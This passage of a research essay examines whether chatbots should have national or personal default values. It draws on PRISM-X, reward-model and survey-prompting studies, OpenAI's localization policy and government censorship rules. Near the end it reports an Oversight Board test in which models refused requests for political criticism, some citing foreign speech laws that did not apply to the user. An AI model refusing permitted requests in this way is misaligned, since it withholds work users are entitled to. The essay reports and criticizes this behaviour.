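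### Blending global, national and personal estimates

A developer can combine these estimates through partial pooling, which gives more weight to whichever is more reliable. In the example, the best weight for the average of a country with n respondents is n/(n + 19), and the global average gets the rest. With five respondents, the country's average gets a weight of about 21%, and the loss is 0.39, compared with 0.54 using the country's average alone. When the developer knows the variances, partial pooling can't do worse on average than the global default.

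The same method works for individuals:

estimate = w × user's average rating + (1 − w) × national average

with w = 0.35 / (0.35 + 0.60/m). After one rating, w is 37%, and after ten it is 85%. The table below shows the resulting loss, assuming that the developer knows the national and global averages exactly.

| Ratings by the user | User's ratings alone | Blended with the global average | Blended with the national average |
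|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No estimate | 0.400 | 0.350 |
| 1 | 0.600 | 0.240 | 0.221 |
| 2 | 0.300 | 0.171 | 0.162 |
| 5 | 0.120 | 0.092 | 0.089 |
| 10 | 0.060 | 0.052 | 0.051 |

Knowing a user's country helps most before the user has rated anything, when it reduces the loss by 0.05. The reduction falls to about 0.01 after two ratings and to almost nothing after ten. National defaults are therefore most useful for new users and for people who never give feedback.

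### What happened when people judged personalized models

These calculations assume that a developer can turn ratings into a chatbot that does what people want. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well this works by inviting back 530 PRISM participants from 52 countries about two years later. Each participant talked to four models side by side without knowing which was which.

All the models were versions of Meta's Llama. The first was the ordinary version. The researchers trained the second further, or fine-tuned it, on the pooled preferences of all PRISM participants. The third had the same kind of training but also learned a short code for each participant from that person's ratings. The fourth received a written description of the participant in its prompt, based either on demographics alone or on demographics plus a summary of the participant's earlier conversations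 and preferences.

| Model | Participants' favorite after one reply | Rating after the conversation, compared with ordinary Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Personalized fine-tuning | 31.8% | +5.8 points out of 100 |
| Pooled fine-tuning | 28.5% | +4.3 |
| Ordinary Llama | 22.0% | 0 |
| Description in the prompt | 17.7% | −3.6 |

Pooled fine-tuning produced about three quarters of the improvement in ratings, even though it treated everyone the same. Adding each participant's own preferences raised ratings by only about another 1.5 points. Including a description in the prompt lowered ratings, but mainly because that model wrote shorter replies.

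Reply length also complicates the comparison between the fine-tuned models and ordinary Llama. Both fine-tuned models wrote longer replies, and an extra 100 characters in an opening reply raised its odds of being chosen by 57%. After adjustment for length, the personalized model kept a clear advantage over ordinary Llama, while the pooled model's advantage shrank more. Personal data may therefore account for more of the improvement than the raw ratings suggest.

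Most participants (92%) agreed that what they had written in 2023 about how AI should behave still reflected their preferences, so changing tastes probably don't explain the small gain from personal tailoring. Kirk and colleagues suggest instead that, if participants returned to topics they had discussed before, the pooled model may already have learned what people who raise those topics tend to like. The experiment had no model tailored to each country, so it can't show whether national tailoring would have done better or worse than personal tailoring.

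The researchers then repeated the experiment with GPT-4o playing each participant. When the simulated users held their own conversations, they ranked the four models in the same overall order as real people did, but they picked the real person's favorite only 32% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. When shown the real person's conversations, they picked the favorite 40% of the time but ranked the pooled model above the personalized one. By comparison, real participants' own ratings and rankings agreed on a favorite 69% of the time. Simulated users can therefore show which model is more popular, but they are a poor test of whether a chatbot suits a particular person.

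### Why personal data may add so little

In *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026) used a form of partial pooling to predict which of two replies a user had preferred. Their method models each user's preferences as a shared set plus a personal adjustment, and penalizes large adjustments. They tested it on choices from PRISM and Community Alignment that weren't used to fit it.

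In Community Alignment, the shared preferences improved accuracy from 64% with a general model to 67%. The personal adjustments changed accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points, even for users with at least 200 recorded choices. For new users with five choices each, they lowered it by 1.2 points. Ideal partial pooling wouldn't do worse on average than the shared preferences, so the method probably gave those five choices too much weight.

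The method can find personal preferences when they are strong enough. When the researchers planted opposite preferences for two groups of users in PRISM's data, accuracy rose from 54% to 83%. But Eldagla and colleagues point out that the original data could still contain weaker preferences, or preferences of a different form. PRISM's replies may also have been too similar to reveal some preferences.

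Another model had more success with a few choices per user. In *P-GenRM* (2026), accuracy rose from 60% with one choice per user to 73% with three on a dataset from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots. A fourth choice made no further difference. Whether personal data helps therefore seems to depend on the method and the data as well as on how much people disagree.

### Reward models for individual countries

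A reward model predicts which replies people prefer, and developers use it to train chatbots. *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (Oh, Deepak and colleagues, 2026) describes separate reward models for Chile, South Africa, New Zealand, Australia, Mexico, Israel and Canada. The researchers trained each one on PRISM choices by people from that country and tested it on choices by other people from the same country. Nobody judged the replies of a chatbot trained with these reward models.

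Ordinary training on a country's choices raised an older general reward model's average accuracy from 58.6% to 62.1%. The researchers' own method, which reached 63.4%, focuses on choices that the general model got wrong, but gives less weight to those it got very wrong, since these may be errors or extreme opinions. With a newer and larger reward model, the gains nearly disappeared. Accuracy was 62.6% before training, 62.9% after ordinary training and 63.0% with the best version of the new method.

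Even the older model's gain of 3.5 points doesn't show that national tailoring works. The general model was trained on other data, so it may have improved by learning what PRISM participants like. To separate the two effects, researchers would need to train a model on PRISM choices from other countries and test it on the same people. Results from Eldagla and colleagues suggest that such a model might keep much of the gain. On PRISM, their shared preferences improved accuracy by about 4 points over a general model without using anyone's country. The two studies used different models and test data, so the comparison is rough.

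The number of people is also small. A country with just over 20 participants would have about three in the test set. Results varied widely between countries. Ordinary training raised accuracy by 9 points for Mexico and lowered it by 2 for South Africa.

Oh and colleagues report a larger gain in predicting how countries answer opinion surveys. Average similarity to the real answers rose from 83% to 90%. But this average covers only Chile, Australia, Mexico and Canada, which they picked because their method had done best there on PRISM. It also measures agreement with survey answers rather than which replies people prefer. Similarly, Agarwal and colleagues evaluated country-tuned models on what seemed typical of a country, not on people's preferences between replies.

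### Telling a model which country the user is from

The easiest way to tailor a model to a country is to name the country in the prompt. In *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026) asked four models 101 questions from the World Values Survey and compared their answers with those of survey respondents in 13 countries. Again, no users judged the models' answers.

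The researchers measured the distance between a model's answer and the range of answers people gave in the country. For a yes-or-no question, this is the proportion of people who gave the other answer. If a country splits 60/40, the distance is at least 0.40 whichever answer the model gives, so even the best possible national default would leave a large gap. When the researchers asked in English and named no country, the average distance was between 0.31 and 0.37. The table shows how much it fell when the prompt named the country.

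| Prompt | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3-235B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I am from" the country | 0.007 | 0.018 | 0.038 | −0.007 |
| Answer as if you are from the country | 0.031 | 0.019 | 0.059 | 0.020 |
| How would someone from the country answer? | 0.073 | 0.019 | 0.075 | 0.034 |

The prompt closest to ordinary use, in which the user mentions their country, had little effect. If all the questions were yes-or-no, Gemini's gain of 0.038 would mean that about four more people in 100 shared the model's answer. Models did better when asked to predict someone's answer, so they contain more information about national differences than they use when answering a user who mentions their country. This may be reasonable, since such a user hasn't asked for an answer typical of that country.

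The gains were largest for questions about religion and for countries such as Jordan, Egypt and India. They were small or negative for the United States, the United Kingdom and Canada, whose answers were already closer to the models' defaults. Borah and colleagues found similarly mixed results for local customs. Describing a person in the prompt made almost no difference for Brazil and tended to make models match British and South African answers less closely.

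Giving a model a more detailed description of a person can improve the fit of its answers without capturing the individual. In *Alignment by Stereotyping*, Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026) gave seven models the age, education, occupation and other traits of 1,000 survey respondents. With these details, five of the models gave answers that correlated more strongly with the respondents' own. But for between 55% and 83% of respondents, depending on the model, these five models' answers were closer to the typical answers of the respondent's group than the respondent's own answers were. For another person from the same group, the figure would be about 50%.

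Zhong and colleagues call this stereotyping. But when only a person's group is known, the group's average is the best guess about them, as measured by squared error. Guessing the average becomes a mistake if the model continues after the user has shown they want something else.

### Choosing between the defaults

A developer can estimate the relevant quantities in the following order, starting with the one that requires the fewest resources. The procedure considers only how well a default fits people's preferences, not other reasons for or against national tailoring.

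1. **The most popular reply in each country.** Survey people who resemble the users the default is for, and show them replies that really differ. If the same reply wins everywhere, choose one global default. For matters of degree, compare the countries' averages instead.
2. **The gain from national defaults.** Where the winning replies differ, calculate how many more people a national default would satisfy in each country. For matters of degree, use the squared distance between the country's average and the global one. A large gain in one or two countries speaks for exceptions there, and a large gain in most countries speaks for national defaults.
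3. **The error in each country's estimate.** For matters of degree, compare the number of respondents with (1 − F)/F. If there are too few, use partial pooling or keep the global default.
4. **Stable personal taste.** Ask some people to judge the same replies again some weeks later. If their tastes are consistent and vary much more within countries than between them, individual tailoring has more to offer than national tailoring. If most of the variation is noise, it has little to offer.
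5. **The gain in actual use.** Let new users compare the tailored chatbot, without knowing which it is, with one trained on the same amount of data from people in many countries. If they don't prefer the tailored one, keep the global default.

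## Arguments for and against national tailoring when the share is small

When only a small share of the disagreement is between countries, there is good reason not to give each country its own default on matters of personal taste. A small share matters much less when the reason for a national version is a country's laws, its schools or its citizens' wish to decide something together. Even a large share isn't enough to justify a national version, because a majority or a government may want a chatbot to withhold things that other people in the country have a right to see.

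### The case against national defaults

When most disagreement is within countries, a national default fits most people little better than a global one. Some researchers add that countries are the wrong unit. *Hire Your Anthropologist!* (2025), a critique of tests of how well language models know different cultures, argues that national borders aren't cultural boundaries. One of these tests puts Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand under a single label, and another equates the Arabic language with Middle Eastern culture. *From Anger to Joy* (2025), a study of the emotions that models attribute to people of different nationalities, concludes that current methods are too coarse to show meaningful variation within countries. *Multilingual != Multicultural* (2025) also suggests looking beyond the national level.

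A national version can also look more successful than it is. Zhong and colleagues point out that earlier studies compared a model's average answers with a group's. A model that gave every Brazilian the same typical answer could score well on such a test, even if many Brazilians wanted a different answer.

National defaults can also mean that people who want the same response get different ones. *Knowing Is Not Telling* (2026) discusses communities in the uplands of southwestern China, Myanmar, Thailand and Laos that have long shared languages, rituals and family ties across borders. China sorted its population into official ethnic groups in the 1950s, so a community may have one official name there and another in a neighboring country. The paper borrows the term "methodological nationalism" for the habit of treating the nation-state as the natural unit of social life.

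Suppose countries A and B are equally large, and 40% of people in A and 70% in B want a chatbot to mention faith when it comforts someone. A global default that mentions faith satisfies 40% of people in A, while a separate secular default for A would satisfy 60%. For every 100 people in A, switching to the secular default would give 60 a reply they prefer and take one away from 40, a net gain of 20. Those 40 would lose out even though most people in B want the same reply as they do. Wightman and colleagues similarly warn in *People Are Not Just Their Countries* that a country's majority profile disregards minority views.

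However, a global default also overrides people's preferences. In the example, it gave 60% of people in A a reply they didn't want. Today's defaults aren't neutral either, since Wightman and colleagues found that models' answers were closest to those of richer and more educated Europeans from more Western countries. Anyone who opposes national defaults to protect minorities therefore has to explain why such a global default is fairer. Both objections are weaker if users can easily change the default.

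OpenAI has suggested that future work could define several defaults that reflect different value systems. If people could choose among them wherever they live, a religious person in a secular country could have the same default as a religious person abroad.

### Replies in favor of national versions

**Laws and institutions are national, whatever people prefer.** Someone who asks how much notice a landlord must give needs the rule that applies where they rent. This is a strong argument for tailoring information to the country, but not for tailoring values. The user's nationality may not matter, because a Spaniard who rents a flat in Berlin needs to know German law.

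Customs are harder to separate from values. Suppose 60% of people in each of two countries would rather keep their shoes on when visiting someone, but hosts expect guests to take them off only in country A. The between-country share of variation in personal preferences is zero, yet a chatbot should give visitors to the two countries different advice. It can do this by considering where the visit takes place, without a separate default for each nationality. The chatbot also has to know how strictly people follow the custom. Borah and colleagues warn that when models treat customs as more binding in some countries than in others, this may reflect stereotypes in the training data rather than real differences.

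**A country's citizens may claim a say over the systems they use.** Citizens disagree about what schools should teach, but a country can still have a national curriculum. By the same reasoning, a country split 60/40 could decide together how a chatbot should behave in its schools and public offices. The argument is weaker for private conversations, where neighbors don't need the same reply. It also requires that citizens really have a say, which an agreement signed by their government doesn't guarantee.

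This can also be a problem in democracies such as Chile. In November 2026, Chile's government signed an agreement with OpenAI on AI in public administration. According to Gestión's *Chile y OpenAI firman acuerdo para la adopción de IA*, the details weren't public, and the opposition politician Gael Yeomans criticized the lack of consultation. She was mainly concerned about what would happen to Chileans' data, not which values a chatbot should have.

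A country's overall profile can be distinct even when its single answers aren't, but this doesn't increase the percentage improvement from national defaults. If the between-country share of variance is 4% for each of a chatbot's 100 settings, replacing global averages with national ones reduces the total squared distance between what people want and what they get by only 4%.

Developers also have to know a country's real profile. Wang notes that naming a country in a prompt can move a model's answers towards what people there think, or towards what others say about them. Answers that match the national average could do so for either reason.

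**Small average differences can matter at the extremes.** Suppose sensitivity to crude jokes follows a bell curve in two countries, with the same spread in each and a between-country share of 4%. A joke that offends only people more than two standard deviations above the midpoint would offend 3.6% of people in the more sensitive country and 1.4% in the other. If offended users stop using the chatbot, it would lose more than two and a half times as large a share of its users in the more sensitive country. But over 96% of people there wouldn't mind the joke, so it may be better to avoid the joke everywhere or let users choose. For the few topics with a large between-country share, a developer can make country-specific exceptions without building a different chatbot for each country.

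### Whether a large share would be enough

Suppose 80% of people in one country and 20% in another want a chatbot to refuse to write poems that mock the head of state. The between-country share is 36%, so a default for each country would fit people's stated preferences much better than a single default. But unlike people who want a warm or short reply, the 80% want to decide what other people can ask for. A survey should therefore ask separately what people want for themselves and what they want the chatbot to do for others.

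International human rights law protects political criticism even when most people dislike it. In *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?*, the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, applies this principle to language models. The Board cites United Nations principles under which companies should look for ways to respect human rights when national requirements conflict with those rights.

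It can also be hard to find out what the majority wants. Freedom House, an American organization that monitors political rights, describes the United Arab Emirates (UAE) as a state that holds no elections and punishes dissent, according to Computer Weekly. People in such a country may be afraid to tell an interviewer that they want a chatbot to criticize the government.

A developer also can't rely on a government to say what its people want. "You can't conflate governments and humans," Kat Duffy of the Council on Foreign Relations says in The Preamble's *The Myth of “Democratic AI”*. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, quoted in the same article, sees value in AI that serves ordinary people in their own languages, but asks how a company that partners with governments will protect human rights against those governments' demands.

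### Which questions data can answer

Some of these disagreements are factual, and researchers could settle them with better surveys or tests, but others are about who has the right to decide.

| Issue | What data can show | What remains a judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Fit | How many people prefer a national default, and how many lose a reply they liked | How large a gain justifies making a minority worse off |
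| Customs | Whether people expect others to follow a custom | Whether a chatbot should encourage someone to follow a custom they dislike |
| A people's say | Whether citizens knew about a decision and supported it | Which decisions a majority may make for everyone |
| National law | What a chatbot leaves out in each country | When a company should refuse to comply or leave the country |

Even a perfect estimate of the between-country share would help only with the first row, and only with part of it.

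### OpenAI's localization policy

OpenAI published its approach to localization in February 2026. The table shows what can differ between countries under OpenAI's rules.

| | Can it differ by country? |
|---|---|
| Language, accent and tone | Yes |
| Cultural norms and values | Yes, within the binding rules of the Model Spec |
| Content that local law prohibits | Yes, but ChatGPT has to tell the user what kind of information it left out and why |
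| The substance and balance of facts | No, for ChatGPT and other products that OpenAI provides directly to consumers |
| Help with persecution, mass surveillance or manipulation | No, for any version |

ChatGPT has to include the notice in every response with missing content, but it doesn't reveal the content. It also has to point out any information it added. In *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi’s G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version* (2026), Reed Albergotti gives the example of a country that bans the promotion of LGBTQ+ content, where someone who asks about gay rights might get a message that the request violates the law.

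Users who see the notice know to look elsewhere, but they still don't get the answer. A reply that leaves out important facts also differs in substance from the full reply people in other countries get. The policy therefore does more to prevent hidden changes than to guarantee everyone the same facts.

A larger gap is that OpenAI makes its promises about facts and notices only for products it provides directly to consumers. The UAE version Albergotti describes is for the country's government, so the published promises about balanced facts don't clearly cover it, though the ban on helping with persecution would still apply. One person who worked on the project said the UAE hopes this version will express a political line consistent with the monarchy's. People in the UAE will still be able to use the global ChatGPT, with restrictions where Emirati law requires them. The policy also leaves open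 who decides what a country's values are.

### The Estonian pilot

Estonia's version of ChatGPT is much easier to justify. In February 2025, OpenAI agreed with the government to give all secondary school students and teachers access to ChatGPT Edu, starting with 10th and 11th graders. The localized version includes Estonian curricula and teaching methods. According to The Innovator, Estonian scientists helped develop it, and the schools want students to use AI to support their learning rather than to cheat.

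Students in Estonia need help with the Estonian curriculum even if they want the same tone as students in Finland. A small between-country share of disagreement is therefore no argument against the pilot, and a successful pilot wouldn't show that countries need chatbots with different values.

Estonia's education minister told Politico that about half of the country's 20,000 upper secondary students were using the platform by May 2026, Fintech Baltic reported. OpenAI is working with the University of Tartu and Stanford to study how AI affects learning among 20,000 students. The study could show whether students learn more with AI, but researchers would also have to compare the Estonian version with the ordinary one to find out whether localization helps.

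OpenAI doesn't seem to have changed its limits on localization since February 2026, but it could, since it describes the Model Spec as an evolving document. Many of its agreements with governments also have little to do with how ChatGPT answers. Eleven countries had signed up by January 2026, according to Business Standard's *With 'OpenAI for Countries', ChatGPT maker seeks to increase global AI use* (2026). The agreement with Norway, for example, is about data centers, and the one with Chile covers support for public administration, training for civil servants and help for startups.

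### Other governments and developers

Some governments already require chatbots to follow a political line. Just Security's *Human Rights at Risk in the Sprint Toward AI Sovereignty*, whose writers also co-wrote a Freedom House report on internet freedom, describes rules in China and Vietnam that make foreign and domestic chatbots follow the Communist Party's position on sensitive topics. Russia and Belarus plan to develop AI based on "fundamental and traditional values", and both governments also cite these values to justify restricting the internet.

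The same article accepts that AI should reflect local culture and that governments can have good reasons to invest in it. India, for instance, is supporting research on models that can handle its many languages. But local knowledge can come with censorship. In a November 2025 experiment, the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek had more information about labor organizing in China than ChatGPT and Gemini did, but suppressed it more aggressively.

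The Oversight Board found no clear answer from AI companies about which principles they apply when national law conflicts with human rights. It recommends that companies publish how they respond to government requests and tell users which country's restriction affected a reply.

The Board also tested ten models from six companies, including Anthropic, Google and Meta, by asking for flyers and poems that criticized governments and leaders. The models refused 14% of requests about countries with permissive speech laws and 34% of requests about countries with restrictive ones. When asked for a protest flyer about the King of Thailand, Gemini 3 Pro cited Thailand's laws against insulting the monarchy, although the Board sent its requests from Australia, where those laws don't apply. The test used only a few prompts and couldn't show why the models refused, but it suggests that one country's restrictions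 can affect users everywhere, even without national tailoring.
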